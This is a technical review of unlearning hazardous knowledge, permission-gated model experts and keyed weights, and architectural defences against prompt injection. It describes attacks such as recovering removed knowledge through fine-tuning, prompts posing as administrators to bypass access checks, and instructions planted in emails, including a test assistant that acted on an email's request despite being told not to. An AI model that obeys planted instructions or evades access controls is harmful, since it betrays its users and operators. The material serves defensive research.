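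The masks and routing penalties made a modest difference. On Intern-S2, training with the gradient mask alone left the biology score at 68.4 per cent after deletion, compared with 64.3 per cent for the full method. Each score comes from a single training run, so some of the gap could be chance.

### Who does the fine-tuning

The rise from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent on Qwen3.5 applies to fine-tuning by the developer, who still has the new experts and can delete them afterwards. Someone who downloads the public model does not have these experts, so any hazardous knowledge their fine-tuning restores stays in the model.

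In the closest test of that situation, the researchers fine-tuned the cleaned model without reattaching the experts. Qwen3.5's score rose from 32.4 to 63.0 per cent, almost exactly what it was before the cleanup, and Intern-S2 also returned to its earlier level. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have undone the effect of RMU but not that of the deletion. That is still better than using the cleanup alone, after which the same fine-tuning took Qwen3.5 back to 78.8 per cent. But someone who downloads the model should expect a score nearer to 63 per cent than to 43.

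The comparison with RMU also depends on the order of the steps. In the experiments, the rival methods came before fine-tuning, which undid some of their effect, while REX's final deletion came afterwards. A developer could instead fine-tune first and apply RMU last, as Li and colleagues suggest for models that stay on the developer's servers. Before fine-tuning, RMU had brought Qwen3.5 down to 44.1 per cent, close to REX's final 42.8, and its MMLU score was higher, at 82.4 against 78.7 for REX. If RMU works as well on a fine-tuned model, REX's advantage at the moment of release would largely disappear, and the case for it would rest on what happens after someone downloads the weights.

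The researchers had removed life-science material from the training mixture, so the biology scores rose without relevant training data, and none of the fine-tuning was meant to recover the knowledge. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) treats such out-of-domain fine-tuning and relearning on the removed subject as separate tests of robustness. REX has undergone only the first. A recovery test would fine-tune the public model on biology papers, ideally after rescaling its attention weights.

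Such a test would be harder to interpret here, because nobody outside the companies that trained these models can easily produce a filtered version for comparison. Researchers could still measure whether the public REX model relearns more slowly than the same model after RMU. But the deletion alone leaves scores of 63 to 70 per cent on biology, so there may not be much to relearn.

### What the multiple-choice scores measure

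According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but a high score doesn't show that a model can combine its facts into a working plan. After RMU, a low score is weaker evidence of missing knowledge, because scrambled vectors can stop a model from processing the question correctly.

Part of the drop in the cleaned REX models' scores on WMDP-Bio may reflect trouble reading the questions. Always picking the longest answer earns 46 per cent, yet these models scored only between 29.6 and 33.6 per cent. A capable model could notice such clues even without knowing the subject. Doshi and Stickland found that rephrasing questions in simple ways, or putting five examples in the prompt, could increase a model's accuracy on unlearning tests more than tenfold. The REX experiments used WMDP in its standard form, without examples.

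The material that REX removed was also similar to the test material. For biology, REX used the texts that Li and colleagues had collected from papers used to write the test questions. The scores might therefore overstate how well REX removes hazardous knowledge from other sources.

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, point out that existing tests of unlearning lack both active attempts to extract the removed information and harmless questions closely related to it. Their extended version, WMDP++, includes both. REX has not yet been tested on the extraction questions. Its 20-point loss on ordinary biology and health subjects suggests that it would also do poorly on the harmless questions, at least on Qwen3.5.

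Usable capability is harder to infer from test scores in cybersecurity than in biology. WMDP-Cyber covers attack techniques and tools, but breaking into a system also takes general programming skill, which REX is designed to preserve. The researchers did not test the models on practical tasks such as finding a flaw in a program.

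## Restricted parameters tied to a user's permission

GRAM's capability profiles and REX's public and full versions require someone to decide which users get the restricted parameters. That decision can't safely depend on the prompt, because a user can type anything there, including a claim to be an administrator. Three designs control access without relying on the prompt. In FlexOlmo, an operator includes or leaves out whole experts, each trained on one owner's data. Policy-Masked Private Experts uses a permission record to determine which experts the router can select. In Tiered Language Models, the released file contains every parameter, and authorised users get a secret key that rearranges some of them.

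### One expert for each body of data

Tying parameters to permissions began as a response to a data protection problem. A company might want to train a coding assistant on all its internal code, although each engineer is allowed to read only some of it. A model trained on everything could reveal code to people without access, while training only on code that everyone can read would make the model less useful. Fine-tuning a separate model for every combination of permissions would be impractical, because 50 restricted collections have more than a quadrillion combinations.

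Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, borrowed a strict standard from computer security called *non-interference*. Suppose that D and D′ are two sets of training data that are identical in every collection a user may read, but may differ in all the others. If a is the list of collections the user may read, the model meets the standard when

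M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x) for every input x

where M_D(a, x) is the full set of output probabilities of a model trained on D. In the example, the company could replace all the code an engineer may not read, retrain the model, and the engineer's suggestions would be exactly the same as before.

To meet this standard, Tiwari and colleagues froze a public model and trained a small adapter, called an expert, on each collection. An ordinary router learns from all the training text, so its choice among permitted experts could reveal something about the forbidden data. The researchers instead used a public model to turn the user's text and each permitted collection into vectors, then activated the experts for the few collections whose vectors were closest to the text's.

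They combined the experts' predictions with a formula from DEMix, the earlier design with one expert per subject that served as a comparison in the gradient routing experiments. Each expert's weight depends on how well it predicted the text so far:

wⱼ = P(text so far | expert j) / Σᵢ P(text so far | expert i)

The calculation uses only permitted experts. With two such experts, if one gave the preceding text three times the probability that the other did, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If they then give the next token probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, the combined probability is 0.35.

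One test treated 50 Reddit forums as restricted collections. The researchers measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Compared with the public model, their design reduced perplexity by 11.5 per cent on average for users with access to one forum and by about 38 per cent for users with access to all 50. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the forums, which does not restrict access to any of them, reduced it by 48 per cent. The design added at most 1.9 per cent to the response time, but only because three processors ran three experts in parallel.

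The researchers also tested users who lacked access to the forum their text came from. With enough other forums available, the predictions were only slightly worse, because experts on related forums made up for most of the loss. Non-interference still holds in this case, because it protects a collection of data and not the subject it covers. A user barred from one chemistry archive could still learn the same chemistry from an expert trained on another.

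A company could also keep the restricted documents in an access-controlled database, as it could with a filtered model. Tiwari and colleagues expect companies to need both document lookup and training. Lookup works well for specific facts, while training is better for a large body of material or a writing style.

### FlexOlmo: experts from owners who keep their data

Hospitals and publishers may be unable to give their data to a model developer. In their 2025 paper *FLEXOLMO*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues describe a way for such owners to train experts separately and combine them afterwards. The researchers tested the method with seven collections that stood in for private data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts.

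Every owner starts from the same public model, which has seven billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of web text. The owner copies the model's feed-forward layers to make a second expert, then trains the two-expert model on their private data. The public expert and the attention layers stay frozen, so each new expert learns to work alongside the public one. This makes it easier to combine with other owners' experts later. The owner sends the trained expert to the developer and keeps the data.

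The router also has to work without joint training. FlexOlmo gives each expert its own row of router weights, rᵢ, which starts as the average vector of sample documents from the owner's data and is then trained with the expert. For a token vector x, a private expert outscores the public one when

rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_pub · x

The bias bᵢ is negative. During training, each private expert was paired only with the public expert, so without the bias the router might send it too many tokens once all the experts are combined. The developer combines the experts by stacking their rows into a single router, and the operator can leave one out by removing the expert and its row.

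In a smaller test with four experts, training each expert alongside the frozen public one raised the average score from 38.8 to 46.7.

The full model has eight experts, including the public one, and uses four of them for each token. It has 37 billion parameters, of which about 20 billion are active at a time. The table compares it with the public model and with separate models trained further on a single collection.

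| Test | Public model | Model trained on the matching collection | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Scientific papers | 48.1 | 52.0 | 54.3 |
| Average of all 31 tasks | 42.4 | 41.8 (mathematics, the best of the seven) | 52.4 |

The specialist models did well in their own subjects but often lost much of their general ability, while FlexOlmo kept most of the specialist and general ability. It also beat the best earlier method of combining separately trained models, which averaged 47.6. Shi and colleagues report a 41 per cent improvement over the public model, but the averages in the table give an improvement of about 24 per cent.

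Keeping the data apart has drawbacks. In the four-expert test, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 51.5, although it used twice as much training computation. With equal computation and half the data, the ordinary model scored 46.3. FlexOlmo also takes more computation to run. Shi's doctoral dissertation, *Breaking the Language Model Monolith* (2026), compares a version with mathematics and code experts to OLMo-2 7B, an ordinary model. After the same amount of training computation, FlexOlmo averaged 52.8 and OLMo-2 averaged 49.8, but FlexOlmo needed 2.5 times as much computation to answer.

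### What it costs to leave an expert out

When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks. The loss in news writing is likely to be small, because the public model scored 76.0 without training on the news collection and the full model scored only 4.7 points more. Leaving out the mathematics expert would probably lower the mathematics score far more, because the public model scored just 8.2 and none of the other specialist models exceeded 14. The loss from opting out therefore depends on how much of the skill the remaining experts have.

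Shi describes the removal as an exact, guaranteed opt-out. This is true of the expert's own weights, but it may not be true of the router if the developer uses an optional training step. In that step, a classifier picks public texts that resemble each owner's private data, and the developer uses them to adjust all the router's rows together. After an owner leaves, the remaining rows could still slightly reflect that owner's data, which would violate the non-interference standard. Skipping the step avoids the problem but lowers the average score from 52.4 to 51.3.

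An expert that an owner contributes may also reveal some of the data it was trained on. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and generated ten continuations per document. FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7 per cent of the documents almost exactly. The separate mathematics model reproduced 1.6 per cent, and the public model, which had not been trained on them, reproduced 0.1 per cent. For sensitive data, the researchers recommend *differential privacy*, a training method that adds noise to limit how much a model can reveal about any one record.

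According to Shi, the Cancer AI Alliance is using FlexOlmo to train a model on clinical records from several cancer centres without moving records between them. In such a project, data owners may want to restrict who can use their experts. FlexOlmo makes it easy to leave an expert out, but the operator needs other software to check each user's permission and apply it to the model.

### Masking the private experts

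*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, August 2026) builds the permission check into the routing step. Huang and Singh freeze a finished mixture-of-experts model, add a pool of private experts to two of its layers, and train only those experts and the part of the router that scores them.

Each request comes with a permission value, τ, which the operator's identity system sets to 1 for an authorised user and 0 for everyone else. The value determines a mask for each expert e:

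- m_e(τ) = 0 if τ = 1 and e is private
- m_e(τ) = 0 if τ = 0 and e is public
- m_e(τ) = −∞ in all other cases

The layer adds the mask to the router's scores and only then selects the experts with the highest totals. Suppose that a layer has two public and two private experts and selects two for each token. The scores here are invented:

| Expert | Router's score | After the mask, permission denied | After the mask, permission granted |
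|---|---|---|---|
| Public A | 1.2 | 1.2 | −∞ |
| Public B | 0.4 | 0.4 | −∞ |
| Private C | 2.5 | −∞ | 2.5 |
| Private D | 0.9 | −∞ | 0.9 |

Without a mask, the layer would select C and A. If permission is denied, it selects A and B. A *softmax*, which turns scores into positive shares that add to 1, then gives A and B weights of 0.69 and 0.31. If permission is granted, the layer selects C and D, with weights of 0.83 and 0.17. The real models have larger pools, so the router still selects from within the permitted pool.

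The limit is strict because the penalty is infinite. If the layer subtracted only 1 from the private experts' scores, C would still have the highest score of the four, 1.5. A user might also find a prompt that raises C's score enough to overcome any finite penalty. With the mask, C can't be selected even if the router gives it a score of 1,000.

The system grants access only if the permission field contains the Boolean value `true`. It denies access if the field is missing, has the wrong name or contains the word "true" as text.

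Stored results could also carry private information into a denied request. A language model normally caches the attention vectors it has computed for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. If a denied request reused the cache from an authorised one, the private experts would influence its output even though they hadn't run for that request. Huang and Singh's system labels every cache with the permission it was created under and rejects any cache whose label doesn't match the current request's permission.

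### Three claims about the private experts

Huang and Singh separate three claims, any of which could be true without the others: no private expert runs when permission is denied, training does not change the public weights, and the private experts make the model better at something.

The test of the first claim used 64 scenarios. Some included prompts that told the model to ignore the denial or were written to look as if they came from an administrator. Others involved damaged permission data, batches that mixed authorised and denied requests, or attempts to reuse a cache. The scenarios produced 56 authorised events and 96 denied ones, and no private expert ran in any of the denied events. Counters attached directly to the private experts matched the system's routing logs.

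The result is good evidence that the researchers implemented the check correctly. It is weak evidence that the model resists persuasion, because a prompt cannot change τ. Only a programming error could have let a private expert run, and the scenarios cover the errors that Huang and Singh thought of. They point out that their audit is not a formal proof.

Three training runs on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, support the second claim. The researchers trained 151 million private parameters and confirmed that a digital fingerprint of the public weights was the same afterwards, so all the new learning had gone into the private experts. But the public model also kept all its existing knowledge, whereas REX tries to move existing knowledge out of the public part.

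The third claim has mixed support. The researchers trained the private experts on 8,524 examples of tool use, in which a model calls other programs to complete a task. They compared the resulting model with the public model and with a LoRA adapter that had almost the same number of trainable parameters. The table gives the percentage of cases each one handled correctly.

| Test | Cases | Public model | Private experts | LoRA adapter |
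|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls similar to the training data | 100 | 56.0 | 61.0 | 55.0 |
| Tool use from an outside benchmark | 75 | 50.7 | 72.0 | 70.7 |
| Sealed test with complex constraints | 160 | 15.0 | 14.4 | not tested |

The 5.0-point gain on the first test comes from only five cases. It passes the one-sided significance test that the researchers chose in advance (p = 0.031), but would narrowly miss the usual 5 per cent threshold in a two-sided test (p = 0.0625). The 21.3-point gain on the outside benchmark is much stronger evidence, because the private experts solved every case that the public model solved and 16 more.

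Some of that larger gain may be due to differences between runs. With permission denied, the model scored 54.7 per cent on the outside benchmark, although it used only public experts and should have matched the public model's 50.7. Huang and Singh note that processing requests in different batches can cause small numerical differences that change the output. The gain is 17.3 points when measured against the denied run.

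The researchers opened the sealed test only once, after they had settled on their methods. The private experts solved 23 of the 160 problems and the public model solved 24. A second model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, improved from 9 to 36 per cent, but this was on tool calls similar to its training data. The private experts therefore help on some tasks, and Huang and Singh conclude that restricting access to new skills is easier than making those skills useful across different tasks.

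### The adapter that kept running

Since the LoRA adapter did nearly as well on the outside benchmark, an operator might prefer to switch an adapter on and off. Huang and Singh added a gate that was supposed to disable the adapter whenever permission was denied. Over 200 denied requests, parts of the adapter still ran 1,225 times, compared with about 2.9 million times when permission was granted.

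The gated adapter failed the standard that no restricted parameters may run, but there is no sign that the stray calls gave denied users any extra skill. When permission was denied, the model with the gated adapter and the model with private experts both scored 54.7 per cent on the outside benchmark.

Huang and Singh limit their conclusion to this implementation, and a better gate might reduce the count to zero. An operator should still count the parameters that actually run, because setting a switch to "off" doesn't guarantee that none do. The same applies to GRAM. Setting tᵢ to 0 ensures that a module adds nothing to the output, but the software may still run the module and multiply its result by zero, which gives the same output as skipping the module but is harder to audit.

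### What has to work for the guarantee to hold

The *trusted computing base* of a system is the software and hardware that must work correctly for its security guarantee to hold. For the private experts, Huang and Singh include:

- the services that identify users and look up their permissions
- the code that turns a permission into a mask
- the routing code
- the signed records that confirm which model is running
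- the separation of caches between requests
- the logging tools used for audits

In this threat model, an attacker can write any prompt, learn from earlier attempts and exploit missing permission data, but can't change the weights, the software or the machine it runs on. An attacker who took over the identity service or stole an authorised user's password could set τ to 1. The agents in the CERT-In advisory got into Indian organisations partly through exposed passwords.

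Even when the restrictions work, an authorised user can pass answers on to someone else. Any tools the model can use need their own permission checks. The researchers did not study whether response times or memory use could reveal something about the private experts.

A user who is denied access to the private experts can still use the whole public model. On the first tool-use test, the public model already solved 56 per cent of the cases, so denying access lowered the score by only five points. Huang and Singh warn operators never to present a denial as proof that a user can't get the model to do something. A developer who wanted to restrict virology this way would first have to keep it out of the public weights, for example by data filtering, and check the result with a recovery test. The mask could then control access to whatever the private experts had learned about virology.

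### A secret key that rearranges the weights

Private experts protect nothing if the developer releases them with the rest of the model. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) introduced *Tiered Language Models*, which are meant to allow full release. Everyone downloads the same file, and an authorised user also gets a small secret key. Earlier designs trained a model to show a skill only when the prompt contained a password, but other researchers found that fine-tuning on a few demonstrations could bring the skill back without the password. In a tiered model, the key changes how the weights are arranged and isn't part of the prompt.

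The key lists swaps covering about 5 per cent of the weights. Each swap exchanges two attention heads, or two feed-forward neurons, in different layers. The swaps leave the weights' values unchanged but alter what the network computes, because a neuron moved from the third layer to the ninth receives different inputs and affects different later layers.

Rearranging an ordinary model's weights in this way only damages it. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5 per cent of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, its score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell from 74.7 to 50.8 per cent. A tiered model therefore has to be trained from the start to work in both arrangements.

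In the first stage of training, the model learns from public text in both its public and its keyed arrangement. If S stands for the weights that the key moves and R for the rest, the updates follow

- gradient for S = ∇L_keyed
- gradient for R = ½ ∇L_public + ½ ∇L_keyed

where L_public and L_keyed are the losses in the two arrangements. The public arrangement has no influence on S, so it learns to rely mainly on R. This resembles gradient routing, except that the arrangement of the model, and not the label on the text, decides which weights may change.

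In the second stage, the researchers freeze R and train S on the private data in the keyed arrangement. The public arrangement still uses the weights in S, in their original positions, so this training could disturb it. A penalty limits the damage:

L = L_private + β · KL(public predictions before ‖ public predictions now)

The second term measures how much the public arrangement's predictions have changed since the end of the first stage, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that change.

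### Results at 180 and 650 million parameters

The researchers used harmless skills as stand-ins for dangerous ones, because their models were too small to have dangerous skills. They trained the keyed arrangement of a 650-million-parameter model on four billion tokens of Spanish. It steadily improved at predicting Spanish, while the public arrangement did not improve. Both arrangements remained about as good at English as before.

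In another test, the researchers trained the keyed arrangement of the larger model to follow instructions. Another language model judged its answers against those of a reference model. The keyed arrangement's win rate rose from about 50 to over 85 per cent. The public arrangement's win rate fell to about 15 per cent, which the researchers say is normal for a model without instruction training.

A model with 180 million parameters then memorised the ages, jobs, hobbies and salaries of 400 invented people. It recalled all of these details with the key and none without it. The small model could also support three levels of access. The first gave users German, the second added Turkish and the third added Spanish.

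Running both arrangements at every step roughly doubles the computation needed for the first stage. In trials with the small model, the researchers ran the keyed arrangement once every 20 steps, which cut the extra computation to about 5 per cent and made the keyed arrangement only slightly worse. The tiered model also needed about 6 per cent more training steps than an ordinary model to predict public text equally well.

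For the larger model, the key could fit in about 13 kilobytes, compared with 11 megabytes for a LoRA adapter of similar ability. Its small size makes it easy to send to authorised users, but also easy for one of them to leak. The developer can't change copies of the model that people have already downloaded, so a leaked key would unlock those copies permanently.

### How well the key protects the hidden skill

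El Feghali and colleagues tested three ways to recover the invented biographies without the full key: fine-tuning the public arrangement on some of the private data, using an incomplete key, and looking for statistical traces in the weights. Fine-tuning recovered none of the biographies that the attacker did not already have. An incomplete key recovered almost nothing until more than 90 per cent of it was known, and then accuracy rose steeply. From the traces, the researchers could partly identify which weights the key moves, but not how it rearranges them.

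These results are encouraging but cover an easy case. The invented people have no connection to one another, so learning about some of them does not help an attacker recover the rest. In a subject such as virology, however, the facts are connected, so relearning some of them may make the others easier to recover. A recovery test with Spanish would have been more informative, if it had included a comparison with a tiered model whose keyed arrangement was never trained on Spanish.

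The researchers acknowledge that they have no mathematical proof of security, that a determined attacker could combine several methods, and that larger models may leak in ways the small ones do not. The paper's title overstates the evidence. So far, the method looks better suited to licensed data or paid features, where a leak would cost money, than to knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

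### Withheld parameters and hidden parameters

These designs differ mainly in what a person who downloads the public model receives. If the developer releases a FlexOlmo model or a policy-masked model without its restricted experts, the file doesn't contain those experts. The person can't study them or extract anything from them, and can only try to teach the public model the subject again. In a tiered model, the file contains the restricted skill. Its protection depends on nobody finding the right arrangement, and attackers can keep trying indefinitely, with methods that may not exist yet.

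El Feghali and colleagues think this drawback is justified. They argue that withholding parameters goes against the purpose of open release and prevents outside researchers from studying how the model works. They also think that distributing and running many separate modules becomes impractical as the number of models and access levels grows. However, the benefit to outside researchers is limited, because without the key they have all the parameter values but can't run the restricted arrangement, which is the one that most needs study.

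On a developer's own servers, withholding is simpler. Users never receive any weights, and the operator can revoke a permission before the next request. But a thief who copied the entire model could use the private experts immediately. With a tiered model, the thief would also need the key, which the developer could store separately. This protection depends on how well the key resists attack, which has so far been tested only on a model with 180 million parameters.

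## ASIDE: marking data so that it is not read as instructions

ASIDE (Architecturally Separated Instruction-Data Embeddings) addresses prompt injection at the point where text enters the model. It changes the vectors that represent data so that they differ from the vectors for instructions from the first layer onwards. Removing or locking a module does not stop prompt injection, because the hostile text usually contains a request for something the model is supposed to be able to do, such as sending an email.

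### Why a command and a document look alike

A language model first looks up each token in an *embedding table*, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The word "send" gets the same vector in a user's instruction as in a stranger's email. The model also receives each token's position, but it has to infer from context whose instructions to follow.

Developers usually mark data by placing special tokens called *delimiters* around each part of the input, or by telling the model in words which part is data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, point out that delimiters are only a few tokens, so their signal may fade over a long document, and that an attacker who learns them may be able to exploit them.

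As in the GitHub case, harmless text can cause trouble too. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) told a simulated email assistant never to act on requests found in emails. When they asked it to summarise a message in which a colleague wanted confirmation that his email had arrived, it sent the confirmation. Ordinary computers have been protected against this kind of confusion for decades. A processor can mark an area of memory as non-executable, and it will then not run anything stored there.

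### The separation score

To measure how well a model keeps the two kinds of input apart, Zverev and colleagues compare its behaviour when the same sentence appears in each. Let g be a model that takes an instruction and some data, s a task, d the data for it, and x an unrelated request called the *probe*. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures how much two sets of output probabilities differ, and E is the average over many examples. The probe is part of the data in the first term and part of the instructions in the second. The score is zero if the model responds the same way in both cases.

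Nobody can compute this exactly, because a model has far too many possible outputs. The researchers therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that is unlikely to appear otherwise. In one example, the task is to judge whether a comment about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe is "Tell me what a group of crows is called." When the probe is among the instructions, the model should answer "murder". When it is at the end of the comment, the model should judge the comment's tone and ignore the request. The practical version of the score is

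separation = (probes answered in the instructions but not in the data) / (probes answered in the instructions)

A second figure, *utility*, is the share of all probes that the model answers when they are among the instructions. Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 probes when they are among the instructions, and answers 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. Its utility is 80 per cent and its separation is 20/80, or 25 per cent. The two figures need to be read together, because a model that rarely answers any probe can get a high separation score from a handful of cases.

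The test set, SEP (Should it be Executed or Processed?), has 9,160 examples. Nine models from 2024 scored between 13.3 and 73.2 per cent on separation, and the larger or newer models in a family tended to score lower. Zverev and colleagues suspect that this is because stronger models were better at doing both tasks at once. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8 to 95.3 per cent, but GPT-4 had helped to write the test. On the seven open models, such prompts raised the average score only from 37.5 to 52.6 per cent. Fine-tuning raised that average to 95.5 per cent but lowered average utility from 67.8 to 50.0 per cent. The researchers concluded that a solution would probably benefit from a change in architecture.

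### Rotating the data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, proposed such a change. A separate embedding table for data would double the number of weights in that part of the model, and training it would take a lot of text with every token labelled as instruction or data. ASIDE instead computes the data vectors from the existing table. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by 90 degrees:

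(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

If a token's vector were (3, 1), the model would receive (3, 1) when the token is part of an instruction and (−1, 3), the same vector rotated by 90 degrees, when it is part of the data. A real vector has thousands of numbers, and ASIDE rotates each pair of them in the same way. The rotation preserves the distances between data tokens, so words with similar vectors still have similar vectors afterwards. It is fixed and adds no weights to train.

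The model then needs fine-tuning, because it was not originally trained on rotated vectors. The researchers trained all the weights for three passes over 51,800 ordinary examples of instructions, inputs and good answers. The examples contained no attacks, so any improvement in resistance to attacks would come from the architecture. On Qwen3-8B, they tried eight angles between 22.5 and 180 degrees, and 90 degrees gave the best separation.

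The software around the model determines which tokens to rotate. An email program, for example, treats the user's request as an instruction and every incoming message as data. A sender can write anything in a message, including fake delimiters, but can't prevent the program from rotating the message's tokens.

### Adding an offset instead

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (ISE), the earlier method from Wu and colleagues, adds one of four vectors to each token, depending on whether the token belongs to system instructions, user instructions, data or the model's own output. If the vector for data were (0.5, −0.2), a data token embedded as (3, 1) would become (3.5, 0.8). Training sets these vectors along with the model's other weights.

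Wu and colleagues tested ISE on Llama-2-13B with data that contained planted instructions. After training on ordinary examples, the model with ISE ignored an average of 66.4 per cent of the planted instructions, compared with 50.6 per cent for a model that used delimiters. When the training examples included attacks, both models ignored over 99 per cent of familiar attacks. When the planted text was moved to a different position, the model with ISE ignored 90.3 per cent of attacks and the model with delimiters ignored 82.9 per cent.

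Zverev and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from ISE when they repeated the comparison on the same base model. The model ignored 55.8 per cent of the planted instructions with ISE, 54.7 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning plus delimiters and an explanatory prompt, and 62.6 per cent with ASIDE. The two groups used different versions of the training data and different settings, so the advantage of ISE may depend on these choices.

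### Separation, utility and attacks

The ASIDE experiments covered six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table gives the SEP results for four of them, in per cent. "Ordinary" means fine-tuning with delimiters and an explanatory prompt.

| Model | Separation: ordinary | ISE | ASIDE | Utility: ordinary | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 | 38.8 | 36.8 | 39.1 |
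| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 57.3 | 66.3 |

ASIDE also had the best separation on the other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but utility fell from 70.3 to 63.0 per cent on Llama 3.1 and from 45.0 to 25.3 on Mistral. Zverev and colleagues attribute the Mistral drop to a brittle measure, because the ASIDE version did slightly better than the ordinary one on a separate test of general answer quality. On that test, ISE did best on all six models, and ASIDE stayed within three points of ordinary fine-tuning on each.

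The researchers then tested the models on standard collections of prompt injections. Averaged over the six models, the success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent for instructions planted in ordinary text, and from 15.3 to 8.8 per cent for those planted in code. On the test from the ISE comparison, the average rate fell from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent. The effect varied widely between models. On that last test, ASIDE cut the rate from 33.4 to 9.6 per cent on Mistral but only from 43.3 to 41.3 per cent on Llama 3.1. When the user tried to override the system's instructions, ASIDE lowered the success rate by about nine points on two tests, by less than three on another, and not at all on the fourth.

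### What changes inside the model

To test whether the distinction lasts beyond the first layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. They used examples in which the data often looked like an instruction, so the wording alone was little help in telling them apart. With ordinary fine-tuning, the classifier became reliable only after several layers. With ISE, it was perfect at the start but did little better than with ordinary fine-tuning in later layers. With ASIDE, it was also perfect at the start and remained the most accurate throughout.

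A model could learn to undo the rotation in its early layers. The researchers checked this by comparing each model's vectors with those of the ordinary model, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. For ASIDE, the similarity started near 0, rose to 0.8 at the eighth layer and then settled at about 0.7. For ISE, it exceeded 0.9 at the ninth layer, so the offset had a weaker lasting effect than the rotation.

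The researchers also looked for a direction in the model's vectors that corresponds to "this is an instruction". In the ordinary model, 39 per cent of the tokens in probes hidden in the data activated it, compared with 15 per cent in the ASIDE model. When the researchers gave only the probe tokens their unrotated vectors in the ASIDE model, without changing the text, the model followed the probes almost twice as often. This is the best evidence that the rotation itself, rather than a side effect of training, makes the model less likely to follow the probes.

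### Later tests and successors

A later test of ASIDE was much less favourable. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied it to GPT-OSS-20B, a newer mixture-of-experts model that reasons before it answers. The test was not fully independent, because some of them had worked on ASIDE. But this also gave them reason to test it fairly, and they tried several ways of adapting it. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, the ASIDE model scored 71.7 per cent and the original 72.0. With five worked examples in the prompt, the ASIDE model fell to 52.1 per cent, while the original scored 68.3. The ASIDE model also lost the ability to call tools. It completed only 10 per cent of the tasks on AgentDojo, a test of assistants that use tools, and almost none on three similar tests.

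The rotation can't have directly caused the drop on MMLU-Pro, because the researchers marked the whole prompt as trusted, so the model rotated nothing. They suspect the fine-tuning, which changed every weight and used only short, single-turn examples. SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model without changing its architecture, also lost accuracy when the prompt contained worked examples. If the researchers are right, training on broader data might restore ASIDE's accuracy, but nobody has shown this yet. The original ASIDE experiments covered only single-turn exchanges.

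Newer designs apply the mark deeper in the network. In *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, Kariyappa and Suh (2025) argue that a signal added only at the input weakens as it passes through the layers. Their method, AIR, adds a learned vector for each privilege level at every layer. With three levels, this adds about 400,000 parameters to a model with eight billion, an increase of 0.005 per cent.

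*Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) also intervenes at nearly every layer but leaves the original weights unchanged. Small added networks adjust the vectors of marked passages, and the model processes unmarked text as before. On Qwen3.5-9B, this raised separation from 24.3 to 98.8 per cent and kept utility at 93 per cent. When Penman fine-tuned LoRA adapters on the same data instead, separation was similar but utility fell to between 64 and 80 per cent. The model could still read the marked text and quoted all 500 test passages exactly. SEP resembles the training data, which favours the overlay, but the overlay also reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 12.8 per cent to zero.

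Penman also found that SEP's grading program sometimes counted a short answer as present when its letters appeared only inside another word. The software that the ASIDE researchers used for TensorTrust, one of the two tests on which ASIDE had lowered the success of user attacks by about nine points, had three defects. These defects make the TensorTrust gain less certain than the separation results.

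Heads of Security (HoS), the method that Shilov and colleagues compared with ASIDE, works on attention. Each attention head learns how far to turn down its attention to untrusted text, using a *gate* between 0 and 1:

new attention = (gate × old attention), rescaled to add up to 1

If a head attends equally to the user's request and a planted instruction, gates of 1 and 0.1 change the shares to 0.91 and 0.09. Other heads can still attend to the untrusted text, so the model can still summarise it. HoS trains only the gate values, and GPT-OSS-20B needs just 18,432 of them. The model scored 67.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro with worked examples, close to the original model's score.

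On Llama-3.3-70B, HoS reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 23.1 to 0.9 per cent without making the assistant less useful. On AgentDyn, another test of tool use, the rate fell from 18.5 to 1.4 per cent, but the share of tasks the assistant completed when there was no attack also fell, from 33.7 to 18.3 per cent. HoS could also make users less likely to hear about an attack, even if it makes them safer from it. When GPT-OSS-20B was asked to summarise emails and flag planted instructions, the original model flagged 11 per cent of them and the HoS model only 3 per cent.

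### A structural limit or a stronger hint

The label on the data is structural because the operator's software assigns it and no wording in an email can remove it. Similarly, a prompt cannot change the permission value in Policy-Masked Private Experts.

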